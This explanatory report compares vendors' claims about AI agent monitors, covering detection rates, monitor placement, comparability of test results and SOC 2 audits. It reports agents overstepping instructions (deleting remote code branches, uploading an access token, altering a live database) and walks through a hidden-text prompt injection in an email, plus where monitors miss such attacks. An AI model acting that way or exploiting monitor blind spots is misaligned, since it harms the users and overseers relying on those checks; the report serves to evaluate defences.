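# Comparing vendors' assurance claims about AI agent monitoring

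## What agent monitors do and what their vendors claim

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools such as files, web browsers, databases or payment services. Its mistakes are therefore actions, some of them hard to undo. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

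An agent monitor is any product or feature that observes an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions in order to record, flag or stop harmful ones. The directory Agent Security Index listed 102 agent security tools in November 2026, most of which monitor agents in some way. Vendors offer detection rates, certificates and scores as reasons to trust their products. Each of these is an assurance claim, meaning a vendor's statement, together with any evidence for it, that its monitor works or that the company runs it properly. When a buyer compares two such claims, which product is better depends on what each monitor can observe.

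### One task and six places to look

Suppose a salesperson asks an AI agent to answer an email from a customer asking for her order history. The agent opens the email, looks up the orders in a database, saves them as a file, sends the file and reports back. Now suppose somebody has hidden a line in the email, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to export the whole customer table and send it to another address. In a prompt injection like this one, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's.

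The salesperson's request is harmless, so a monitor that checks it will find nothing wrong. The attack arrives in the email, so a monitor that scans retrieved content has the first chance to catch it. The attack may next show up in the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The model then makes a tool call, which gives the mail program the recipient and attachment. This is a monitor's last chance to stop the table from being sent. The output may be an accurate message telling the salesperson that the customer has her file, in which case a filter that reads only the output will pass it. The log records all of these steps for later review.

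Products cover different parts of this path. For agents built on Foundry, its development platform, Microsoft offers checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview and run only if the customer switches them on for that agent. A newer Microsoft design, the Agent Control Specification, has eight points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, and at each a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A rule checks the address just before the mail tool runs and denies the call if the address is external. Such a rule would stop the theft without analyzing the email's content, but it would also block the salesperson's honest request, because their customer is outside the company too.

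Datadog, which sells monitoring software, argues that where a check is placed can matter as much for security as the logic inside it. Giving a monitor more information does not always improve it. The monitor that Anthropic built for Claude Code, its coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own prose because its explanations might lead the monitor to a bad decision, and they remove tool results because injected instructions arrive through them. (A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent.) When Anthropic put the removed material back, the monitor did worse on the test cases. Without that material, however, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. It also cannot catch an agent whose reasoning shows bad intent while its actions look innocent, so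 Anthropic regards monitoring of reasoning as a complement.

### Basic terms

Detection means that the monitor identifies a harmful event and records or reports it, while prevention means that it stops the harmful outcome. If a customer table leaks at 9:04 and the monitor sends an alert at 9:05, it has detected the leak but not prevented it. Microsoft makes this distinction in its settings for models, where a control can either "annotate" risky text or "annotate and block" it.

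In a model refusal, the agent's own model reads the hidden line and refuses to follow it, with no help from the monitor. The table is not stolen, so a test that counts only stolen tables will wrongly credit the monitor.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful events it fails to catch, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate events it wrongly flags or blocks. Raising the threshold, which is how suspicious an event must look before the monitor acts, usually lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. The labels for threshold settings can be misleading. For violent content, Microsoft lets customers choose between Low, which flags everything from mild cases upward, and High, which flags only the worst cases. Microsoft's table of these settings describes High as "most restrictive", although it lets the most content through.

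An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on a statement a company has made about itself. A certification is a formal decision that a product or organisation meets a published standard.

### Types of product

Logging and tracing tools record what an agent did. Langfuse, one of the best known, has more than 50,000 companies as users, according to its *Security & Compliance Overview*. These tools detect harm only if a person or another program searches the records for it, and they usually cannot stop anything, but they are still called monitoring. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, lists Langfuse and Datadog among off-the-shelf solutions and takes its definition of agent monitoring from a vendor, ZBrain. Under that definition, the purpose is to see that an agent works "reliably, fairly, and efficiently",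 which a tool could do without ever detecting theft.

Filters on a model's input and output look for injected instructions, leaks of private data or forbidden content. Examples include Lakera Guard, now owned by the security company Check Point, and the guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry.

Gateways sit between an agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface, and a gateway on that route can inspect every request that passes through it. TrueFoundry's gateway runs checks before and after each model call and each tool call. For instance, it can verify permissions before a database query runs and remove passwords from the results.

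Some platforms monitor all the agents in a company. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian searches employees' computers for unapproved agents and enforces policy inside supported ones. It also links what a user asked for to what the machine then did, and can cut off access to a model with what CrowdStrike calls a kill switch. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane is similar in scope and traces whole runs, including reasoning steps.

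AI laboratories also run monitors on their own agents. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code is called auto mode, and OpenAI's monitor for its coding agent, Codex, is called Auto-review. In each case one company controls the model, the agent and the monitor, which makes the engineering easier but makes it harder for outsiders to tell which of the three prevented a given harm.

The product categories overlap. Lakera Guard began as a filter, and its current owner sells a tier that also finds agents and rates their risk. A buyer who asks for "agent monitoring" may therefore receive offers for products that do very different jobs.

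### Four current claims

CrowdStrike's page for *Falcon Guardian* advertises 99% "Detection efficacy of prompt attacks" and a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributes both figures to internal benchmark testing. CrowdStrike does not define efficacy there or give the number or kind of attacks, the product version, the test date or the false positive rate. Without the false positive rate, the 99% figure means little, because a monitor that flagged every message would detect 100% of attacks. AppSec Santa, a review site, lists the same 99% for a CrowdStrike product called Falcon AIDR, with a delay below 30 milliseconds. The product, the test or the wording has presumably changed, but a reader cannot find out which.

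AegentScore, from the Singapore company Zypero Intellect, is a continuously updated risk rating for AI agents that the company likens to FICO, the American credit score. In its entry in IBM's directory of partner products, Zypero promises "fast, comparable risk reads", but it also lets customers configure the metrics and weights to suit their own priorities. This makes scores harder to compare between customers. A credit score lets a lender compare two strangers because the same formula has scored both, whereas a bank and an insurer that have each chosen their own weights no longer share a formula. The score also rates the agent rather than the monitor, and Zypero's entry gives no evidence that the monitor notices what it should. IBM says it does not validate what companies write in the directory unless it notes otherwise.

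Certificates are better supported, but they don't show how well a monitor detects problems. Langfuse reports yearly SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 audits, along with outside penetration tests. A SOC 2 report is an attestation about a company's controls, while ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. According to Langfuse's *ISO 27001 Compliance*, the certificate covers the management system behind the company's cloud service. Customers on paid plans can see it on request. This certification matters for a tool that stores customers' prompts and data, but it doesn't show whether anyone would spot the stolen customer table in the traces, and Langfuse doesn't claim that it does. A certificate may also apply to an agent rather than a monitor. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its own agents had met AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

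Anthropic's published error rates for its own monitor are by far the most informative of the four. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic also breaks the results down by stage. A fast first filter, set to err on the side of blocking, wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of the real cases. A slower second check then reviews whatever the filter flagged. This makes the monitor less cautious overall, so false positives fall to 0.4% but misses rise to 17%.

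The sample of real cases is small, as Anthropic admits, because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture it. Three more misses would have raised the miss rate to about 23%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports more favourable results. The company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one permission request hid a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a British safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in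 response. Anthropic warns readers not to treat this as the miss rate on real traffic.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. With no safeguards running, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. Anthropic's perfect score therefore comes almost entirely from the models' own resistance, which left very few attacks for its monitor to stop. OpenAI's monitor stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic says that the results measure the underlying model more than a full set of safeguards. It also names the versions tested and notes that OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review.

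Auto mode has published miss rates of 5.7%, 7%, 11% and 17%, from different tests and stages of its development. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the miss rate was 81%. These figures are compatible because the agent was trying to do something different in each case.

### How much evidence is public

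A survey of the agents themselves suggests that this sort of disclosure is rare. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests. Eight of the fields concern safety, including guardrails, safety evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information.

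The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Developers report safety evaluations in a document called a system card. Four agents had one that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model ...".

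Certificates were far easier to find, with only five of the 30 agents lacking a documented compliance standard. HubSpot's Breeze agents are typical. The company lists SOC 2 among its credentials and reports a penetration test by an outside firm, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, and some developers may well have tested in private. All had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The data are from the end of 2025, before Anthropic published much of its material on auto mode. They also cover agents rather than the products that monitor them, so they are indirect evidence about monitor vendors. Still, if the makers of the most widely used agents publish certificates more readily than test results, monitor vendors may well do the same.

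### The buyer's problem

A bank's security team comparing these four claims would see a 99% figure from one vendor, a score from another, a certificate from a third, and an admission from the fourth that its monitor missed 17% of the dangerous actions in its most realistic test. The 99% figure looks best on paper because its vendor has disclosed the least about it. A team that chose on this basis would penalize the only vendor that tested its monitor on real failures and published what the monitor missed.

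The team could run its own trial, as Lakera advises buyers to do. This involves collecting attack data and the application's ordinary traffic, checking what the filter flags at different sensitivity levels, and then measuring true and false positives under the chosen policy. The advice is sound, but each trial covers only one product in one company. A team with a shortlist of six products would have to run six trials, and another bank would have to run its own.

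For now, buyers can rank agent monitors by price, features or number of certificates, but they have no sound way to rank them by how much harm each would stop. Ready-made comparisons do not fill this gap. Arcjet, a competitor of Lakera, compares the two companies on documented features, deployment and price. The Agent Security Index checks its entries against vendors' own sites and has a field for each tool's lab result, but in November 2026 that field was marked "pending" for Lakera Guard, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and the other filters at the top of the list. Specialists are short of methods too. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on workshops and a literature review, records practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

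## What makes two claims comparable

Whether two advertised detection rates are comparable depends on how each vendor measured its rate. Suppose two vendors, Alder and Birch, charge the same price for their monitors and both advertise "99% detection". If a bank's security team concludes that the products are equally good and chooses the one with the nicer dashboard, it is assuming that the two figures are comparable.

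*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is meaningful to compare attack success rates, the share of attacks that make an AI system misbehave. A detection rate is much the same kind of number, except that it counts the defender's successes instead of the attacker's. Each rate is an estimate, made from a sample, of the underlying quantity the reader wants to compare. The comparison is meaningful only if it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. The paper gives a medical example of a failure, in which researchers compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. This favours the new drug, because its patients have to survive one year less, and enrolling more patients would not remove the advantage.

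### Seven things a claim must name

For an agent monitor, a comparable claim is one that names all of the following:

1. the tested configuration, meaning the exact product version, settings, agent, model and tools;
2. the harms covered;
3. what counts as success;
4. the test conditions, including the attacks, the ordinary traffic and the number of tries each attacker had;
5. the measure, with its uncertainty;
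6. who ran the test;
7. the date.

Two such claims are comparable if all these items except the product match, or if a reader can work out the effect of any differences. Suppose Alder and Birch match on six items and differ on one.

If Alder tested with every optional check switched on and Birch tested with its default settings, Alder's customers may never see 99%. If Alder's attacks came from malicious users typing into a chat window and Birch's arrived in emails and web pages, Alder's figure doesn't cover attacks like the hidden line in the salesperson's email.

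Alder and Birch may measure success differently. Alder may count an alert while Birch counts only harm that its monitor stopped. Alder may also count messages while Birch counts attackers, each of whom gets a hundred tries. A monitor that misses one message in a hundred, independently each time, will let 63% of those attackers through at least once, so 99% by Alder's count would be 37% by Birch's. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a published comparison that gave one attack method a single try per goal and its rival 392. Refusals by the agent's own model can also be credited to a guardrail. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a guardrail produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it in three settings that a results table would describe identically.

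Test conditions can matter just as much. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a test of LLM Guard, a prompt injection filter, on a set where harmless prompts contain language that looks like an attack. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, the filter caught none of the attacks. At 5%, it caught 0.29% of them. If Birch tested on material like that and Alder tested on attacks mixed with harmless prompts that look nothing like attacks, Birch has by far the better product.

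Two vendors can report the same catch rate with different degrees of certainty. A vendor that caught 99 attacks out of 100 can be fairly confident only that its true rate lies between about 95% and just under 100%, while one that caught 9,900 out of 10,000 knows its rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Larger samples don't fix errors in the marking, however. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and an automated judge marks 80% of the outputs correctly for each system. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, attacks appear to succeed 46% of the time on one and 60% on the other.

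The last two items matter as well. If Alder ran its own test, it could have run it five times and published the best result. If Alder tested in January and Birch in November, the same attacks may have become easier or harder in between. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from a standards body for security testing, warn that an update to the agent's model may defeat an attack before the monitor has to act.

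A bare claim of "99% detection" suffers from what measurement science calls definitional uncertainty. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines this as the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the description of the thing measured. In practice, no measurement of that thing can be less uncertain than this. A vendor that has not settled what "detection" means therefore cannot remove this uncertainty by running more tests.

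By this standard, CrowdStrike's 99% claim isn't comparable because it omits most of the seven items. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes much closer, which also makes it easier to criticise. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to report most of the seven items. The draft's minimum list omits the tester's name and the date, presumably because any test report has them on its cover. But vendors tend to leave both out when they quote a single number from the report on a website.

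### Four meanings of "comparable"

Zypero promises "comparable" risk scores. The word has at least four possible meanings, each stricter than the one before.

In the weakest sense, two results are comparable if they are stated in the same terms. JCGM's measurement vocabulary calls this *metrological comparability of measurement results* and requires only that both results trace back to the same reference, such as the metre. Its example of two comparable results is the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London. Two miss rates are comparable in this sense even if one comes from artificial data thefts and the other from real accidents.

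They are not comparable in the second sense, which requires the same test, not just tests that share a name. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test what language models know about security, and both ask models to score the severity of software vulnerabilities and to identify who carried out an attack. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes the expectation, called convergent validity, that tests of the same skill should rank models alike. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that these two did not. Across ten models, the agreement between their rankings was 0.29 for vulnerability scoring and 0.24 for attribution, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the benchmarks ordered about 29 of the 45 pairs of models the same way, when guessing would have given 22 or 23. Some models' ranks differed by five places between the benchmarks.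 The benchmarks had different rules for extracting an answer from a model's text, accepting an attacker's aliases and scoring.

In the third sense, two products are comparable if they come out in the same order whenever a competent tester repeats the test. Using the same test doesn't guarantee this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those of HELM, a public collection of results, on 14 benchmarks that both had run. On ten, the average correlation was 0.74. On the other four it was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not, which changed the format of the answers. This evidence is weak because only three models appeared in both collections, and with three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. But such differences in test setup are common, and a monitor's threshold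 can have a similar effect. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, trained one detector five times and used the same procedure to choose its threshold each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside products in the same test kept their own settings. A ranking from such a test could put one product above another simply because it had been set to flag more readily.

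The fourth meaning, and the one that matters to a buyer, is that the results are informative about the buyer's own deployment. Suppose Alder beats Birch every time anyone repeats a test with email agents. A bank whose agents write software still doesn't know which monitor to buy. Rankings of language models, for example, can change a lot from one kind of test to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of model pairs swap places between questions on science and questions on art and sports. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks that followed, and the top three were seldom the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are closer to monitors, and reports a 57.2% drop in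 performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks.

A stable order is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. Choosing from the shortlist takes results that bear on the buyer's own agents.

### The same claim with different support

Suppose Alder and Birch agree on wording, and each claims that its monitor "stops 99% of attempts to send customer records outside the company". They could still have very different grounds for the claim.

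Engineers in fields such as aviation and rail set out such grounds in an assurance case. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) defines an assurance case as a checkable document that argues for a claim from evidence in a stated context. Alder's evidence is a laboratory test in which its monitor stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts, and its argument is that these attempts resemble the ones its customers will face. Birch's evidence comes from a year of service, in which its monitor stopped 990 attempts and customers reported ten that it had missed. Birch's argument works only if customers notice every theft, and a company that relies on a monitor to spot thefts will probably overlook the ones the monitor misses.

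According to the standard, there can be doubt about the step from evidence to claim, the context, or the evidence itself. Birch's main weakness is the step from evidence to claim, because nobody has counted the thefts that went unnoticed. Alder's is the context, because laboratory attacks may not resemble a criminal's. Either vendor's evidence could also be flawed, for instance if Alder's engineers marked their own failures generously. Readers can't see any of these problems from the 99% figure or the sentence that states it.

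The standard also requires a record of each piece of evidence, with its scope, its uncertainty (including how far to trust the source) and the assumptions behind it. Birch would have to write down that it assumes customers report every theft, and a careful buyer would probably reject its case for that reason. The standard is meant to make assurance cases more consistent and comparable, but it places no requirements on the quality of their contents. Birch's case could follow the prescribed structure and still be a bad argument, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the evidence is good enough.

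### The case for comparability

Few buyers have time to read a full assurance case for every product on a shortlist. They would like somebody to test the monitors and publish a grade. The case that such grades would let them compare vendors rests on seven premises:

1. Vendors can state their claims in common terms.
2. The evidence concerns the monitor's effect, and not only the presence of controls or the thoroughness of checking.
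3. A shared test can measure that effect with known error.
4. Vendors neither game the scores nor overstate them.
5. Testers are free to report what they find.
6. The results hold in the buyer's own deployment.
7. A grade can sum up the results without misleading.

If all seven are true, a buyer can compare two monitors by comparing their grades.

### Can vendors state their claims in common terms?

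In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) counted more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance in general and found no common vocabulary among them. Some frameworks defined two terms by reference to each other. One well-known scheme treats safety and security as a single theme, while NIST pairs security with resilience and treats safety separately. Ward and colleagues warn that people who use such terms differently work at cross-purposes.

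Still, most of these frameworks cover fairness, privacy, human rights and much else, and it is harder to agree on a definition of fairness than on whether a customer table left the company's systems. Ward and colleagues also sorted the whole collection into 11 categories and 66 narrower needs, each with a definition. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary volume of the assurance standard, likewise describes neighbouring fields as using different words for shared concepts. If that is right, patiently translating terms between fields should resolve much of the confusion.

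Converting two claims to common terms also requires enough published detail. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own prompt-injection detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain that published results in their field use ad hoc datasets, undisclosed thresholds and inconsistent definitions of an attack. They adjust their detector's threshold until its false positive rate matches a rival's published rate, then compare detection. This is a sensible way to make the claims comparable, although they concede that choosing the threshold on the same data they score slightly inflates their product's results. The method fails when the rival has not published a false positive rate. Lakera had given none for three sets of attacks, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%, and the comparison on those sets is only as reliable as that assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same difficulty with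 attack success rates, where outsiders often cannot correct a mismatch afterwards unless the original testers kept very detailed logs.

A more basic objection is that products built differently have no common task. A filter reads incoming text, a gateway checks tool calls and a tracing tool keeps records, so it may not make sense to ask which is best at detecting attacks.

AMTSO compares monitors by the damage that results when each faces the same attack. Under its draft guidelines, a product should not score differently because of where it sits, provided that it protects the user equally well, and it should get credit for stopping an attack at any point. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden line telling an agent to send out the customer table. A filter that deletes the line and a gateway that blocks the outgoing message both keep the table inside the company, so both should get full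 marks. AMTSO adopted and published the guidelines on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. Testers also have shared names for the attacks. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios and links them to two public catalogues of threats to AI systems, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS.

The objection is still partly right, because AMTSO also wants each test to reflect what the product claims to do. A monitor for browser agents should face different tests from a monitor for software developers' agents, and a product that doesn't process images shouldn't be marked down for missing an attack in an image. This is fair to vendors, but it gives an advantage to those that claim less. If Alder claims to inspect only text and Birch claims to inspect text and images, Alder may well score higher even though it protects its customers from fewer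 kinds of attack. Buyers therefore need to see each product's scope next to its score, and can compare two products directly only on the harms that both claim to cover.

Tracing tools are the hardest to compare because they detect nothing until somebody searches the records. A tester could measure such a tool together with a particular person or program reading its logs, but the result would apply only to that combination. Comparing a tracing tool such as Langfuse on its own with a gateway on thefts prevented would be unfair.

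So the first premise is true of monitors that claim to detect or prevent the same harms, as long as their vendors disclose the seven items. Vendors can do this even if their monitors differ in design.

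## Showing that controls exist: the case of SOC 2

A vendor can make a clear claim about detection and then support it with evidence about something else. If a bank asks Alder for proof that its monitor works, Alder may well send a SOC 2 report, since corporate buyers often request one. The report will show that Alder follows certain procedures, but it probably won't show how many thefts those procedures catch, which is the evidence that the second of the seven premises requires.

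### What is in a report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The scheme belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Only licensed accountants can issue a SOC report. A control is any procedure or mechanism that helps a company meet an objective, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every software change.

AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) sets out what the controls must achieve in five categories. The accounting firm Baker Tilly reproduces the definitions in *SOC 2 trust services criteria*. Security means protection against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage. Availability means customers can use the system when they need it. Processing integrity means processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Confidentiality concerns information the company has agreed to keep secret, and privacy concerns personal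 information.

AICPA also publishes a sample report, the *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), which has four parts: management's description of the system, management's assertion that the description is fair and the controls adequate, the auditor's opinion on those statements, and a list of the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor judges the controls by the trust services criteria and the description by a separate set, AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025).

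According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, AICPA's magazine, every SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion on the description and on the design of the controls, and some also contain an opinion on whether the controls worked. In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls, as designed on a particular date, would meet the criteria if people followed them. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often between three and twelve months. A Type 1 report dated 1 March could confirm that Alder had a sensible procedure for reviewing alerts on that day, but only a Type 2 report could confirm that staff were still following it in June.

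When a test finds a failure, the auditor records an exception, such as two of the 25 sampled alerts waiting three days for review. A report with exceptions can still have a clean, or unqualified, opinion, because the auditor may decide that other controls made up for the failure. More serious problems lead to a qualified opinion, which means that the controls met the criteria except in a stated respect, and the most serious lead to an adverse opinion.

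SOC 2 therefore has no pass mark, and AICPA does not regard a SOC 2 report as a certification, a point covered in a *Journal of Accountancy* podcast episode on the scheme's credibility. A vendor with a qualified opinion can truthfully announce that it has completed a SOC 2 audit.

The public usually sees only that announcement. AICPA restricts the full report to customers, prospective customers and others who know enough to interpret it, and vendors usually ask these readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A bank can get both Alder's report and Birch's if it asks, but it can't publish a comparison for other banks. AICPA also has a public version, called SOC 3, which leaves out the tests and results. Researchers who work from public documents, as Staufer and colleagues did for their index of agents, can often record that a company has a SOC 2 report without learning what the auditor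 found.

### What the company under audit decides

The AICPA writes the criteria, but the company under audit makes many of the choices that determine what a clean report means, including which of the five categories to cover. A report can cover any or all of them, according to the accounting firm KLR in *Understanding the Trust Services Criteria*, though nearly every report includes security.

Management also defines the system. CPA Exams Mastery's *SOC 2® Description Criteria and System Boundaries*, a study guide for accountants, explains that this means deciding which hardware, processes, people and data flows are in scope. The auditor can object to a misleading boundary, but a narrow one is legitimate as long as the description discloses it accurately.

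When the current SOC 2 description criteria were new, the accounting firm Plante Moran expected two of the nine to matter most (*AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports*, 2019). One requires a company to disclose its principal commitments to customers, and the other requires it to disclose certain incidents. The commitments matter because the auditor does not measure the controls against a fixed level of safety. What compliance requires depends on the organization's "own stated objectives", according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*.

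The company designs the controls as well. The AICPA supplements each criterion with "points of focus", which are suggestions about what good controls might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company does not need a control for every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls together satisfy the criterion.

Finally, the company can leave a subcontractor's controls out of the audit, as long as the description explains what the subcontractor does and which controls the company relies on it to have. For most software companies, the excluded subcontractor is a cloud host. For a monitoring vendor, it could be the supplier of the language model that decides whether an action looks harmful, and the audit would then not cover the component that does the detecting.

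Suppose Alder and Birch both have Type 2 reports with clean opinions and no exceptions:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three months | Twelve months |
| Categories | Security | Security, availability, processing integrity |
| System | The website where customers read alerts | The website and the service that inspects agents' actions |
| Supplier of the model that judges actions | Excluded | Included |

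Alder's auditor never looked at the part of the product that inspects actions. Both vendors can still display the same SOC 2 logo, and both will give the same answer to "SOC 2 Type 2, yes or no?" on a procurement form.

A careful reader of the full reports could find all these differences, but it would take some work because AICPA prescribes no format for the description, so the same facts may appear under different headings. The audit firm Linford & Co says that auditors often draft the description for the company to review. This probably makes descriptions more complete, since auditors know the criteria better than most start-ups do, but the auditor then gives an opinion on its own text.

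### A control that passes and a monitor that fails

Suppose now that Alder and Birch have made identical choices, and that both have a control that reads "Analysts review every alert within 24 hours." During the audit year, AI agents at each vendor's customers attempt 400 harmful actions. To keep the numbers simple, neither vendor's monitor raises false alarms. Alder's monitor misses half of the harmful actions and raises 200 alerts, all of which its analysts review within a day. Birch's monitor catches 380, so its analysts have almost twice as many alerts to review, and they are late with 19.

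Each auditor asks for a list of the year's alerts, picks 25 at random and compares the time of each alert with the time of its review. Alder's auditor is certain to find no exceptions. Birch's auditor has about a 73% chance of drawing at least one late review and recording an exception. If that happens, the bank will see an exception only in Birch's report, although Birch's analysts reviewed 361 harmful actions in time and Alder's reviewed 200.

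Neither auditor made a mistake. The control is about alerts, so the auditor samples from the alerts, and the 200 harmful actions that Alder's monitor missed produced none. To find such misses, somebody would have to stage attacks and count how many the monitor caught, which is different from checking that analysts did their job on time.

In this example, Alder's control exists and operates as described. How much harm it prevents for customers depends on the monitor's miss rate, which is not in the report. If Alder raised the monitor's threshold, the monitor would miss more thefts, yet the control would be easier to pass because analysts would have fewer alerts to review.

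A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks that a control is present. If an auditor checks 25 alerts and finds no late reviews, the true share of late reviews could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Auditors also interview staff and inspect the system's settings, but a finding of "no exceptions" still doesn't establish that there were no failures.

Under SOC 2, a company has to disclose an incident only if the company has identified it and it either came from a faulty control or caused a serious failure to meet a commitment. If Alder's monitor misses a theft and the customer never notices it, Alder doesn't have to disclose the theft.

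### Could a SOC 2 audit cover detection?

AICPA's criteria don't rule this out. One security criterion covers monitoring systems for signs of malicious acts, and its points of focus include a process for checking that detection tools work. Alder could adopt a control under which its engineers stage 500 attacks on the monitor each month and investigate whenever it catches fewer than 95% of them. An auditor could confirm that the engineers ran the tests and followed up on poor results. For a buyer, this would be much better evidence than the speed of alert reviews.

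It still wouldn't make Alder comparable with Birch. Birch might set its own bar at 80%, or use easier attacks, and get an equally clean report. Birch could also omit the control, because points of focus are optional. And the criterion covers how a company protects its own systems, so an auditor might reasonably accept tests of the tools that guard Alder's servers and never consider the monitor that Alder sells.

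The company's commitments could also bring detection rates into the audit. If Alder listed 99% detection among its principal commitments, the auditor would have to consider whether its controls gave reasonable assurance of achieving it. This might fit the processing integrity category, since a monitor that wrongly passes a theft has not processed it accurately. But Alder has good reason to commit to something easier, such as keeping customers' data encrypted, because promising a detection rate would make the audit harder and the resulting report would look no different from the outside.

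AICPA is revising the criteria. Its October 2026 exposure draft adds points of focus on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and AI governance, as Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The draft would also merge overlapping criteria and reorganise the rest to make reports easier to use. Comments are due by 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. AICPA has also proposed changes to the description criteria, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

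These changes should help a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor has thought about prompt injection at all. They would not produce a miss rate, because a filter of any quality could address a point of focus on prompt manipulation. AICPA is pursuing AI agents separately. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes AICPA's partnership for this work with the company behind AIUC-1, a standard often called a SOC 2 for agents.

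### Delve and the quality of audits

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the start-up Delve of arranging audits in which, unlike in the examples so far, hardly anyone had done the auditing work. Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023, sells software that automates preparation for SOC 2 and similar audits. It had reached a $300 million valuation and had the backing of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

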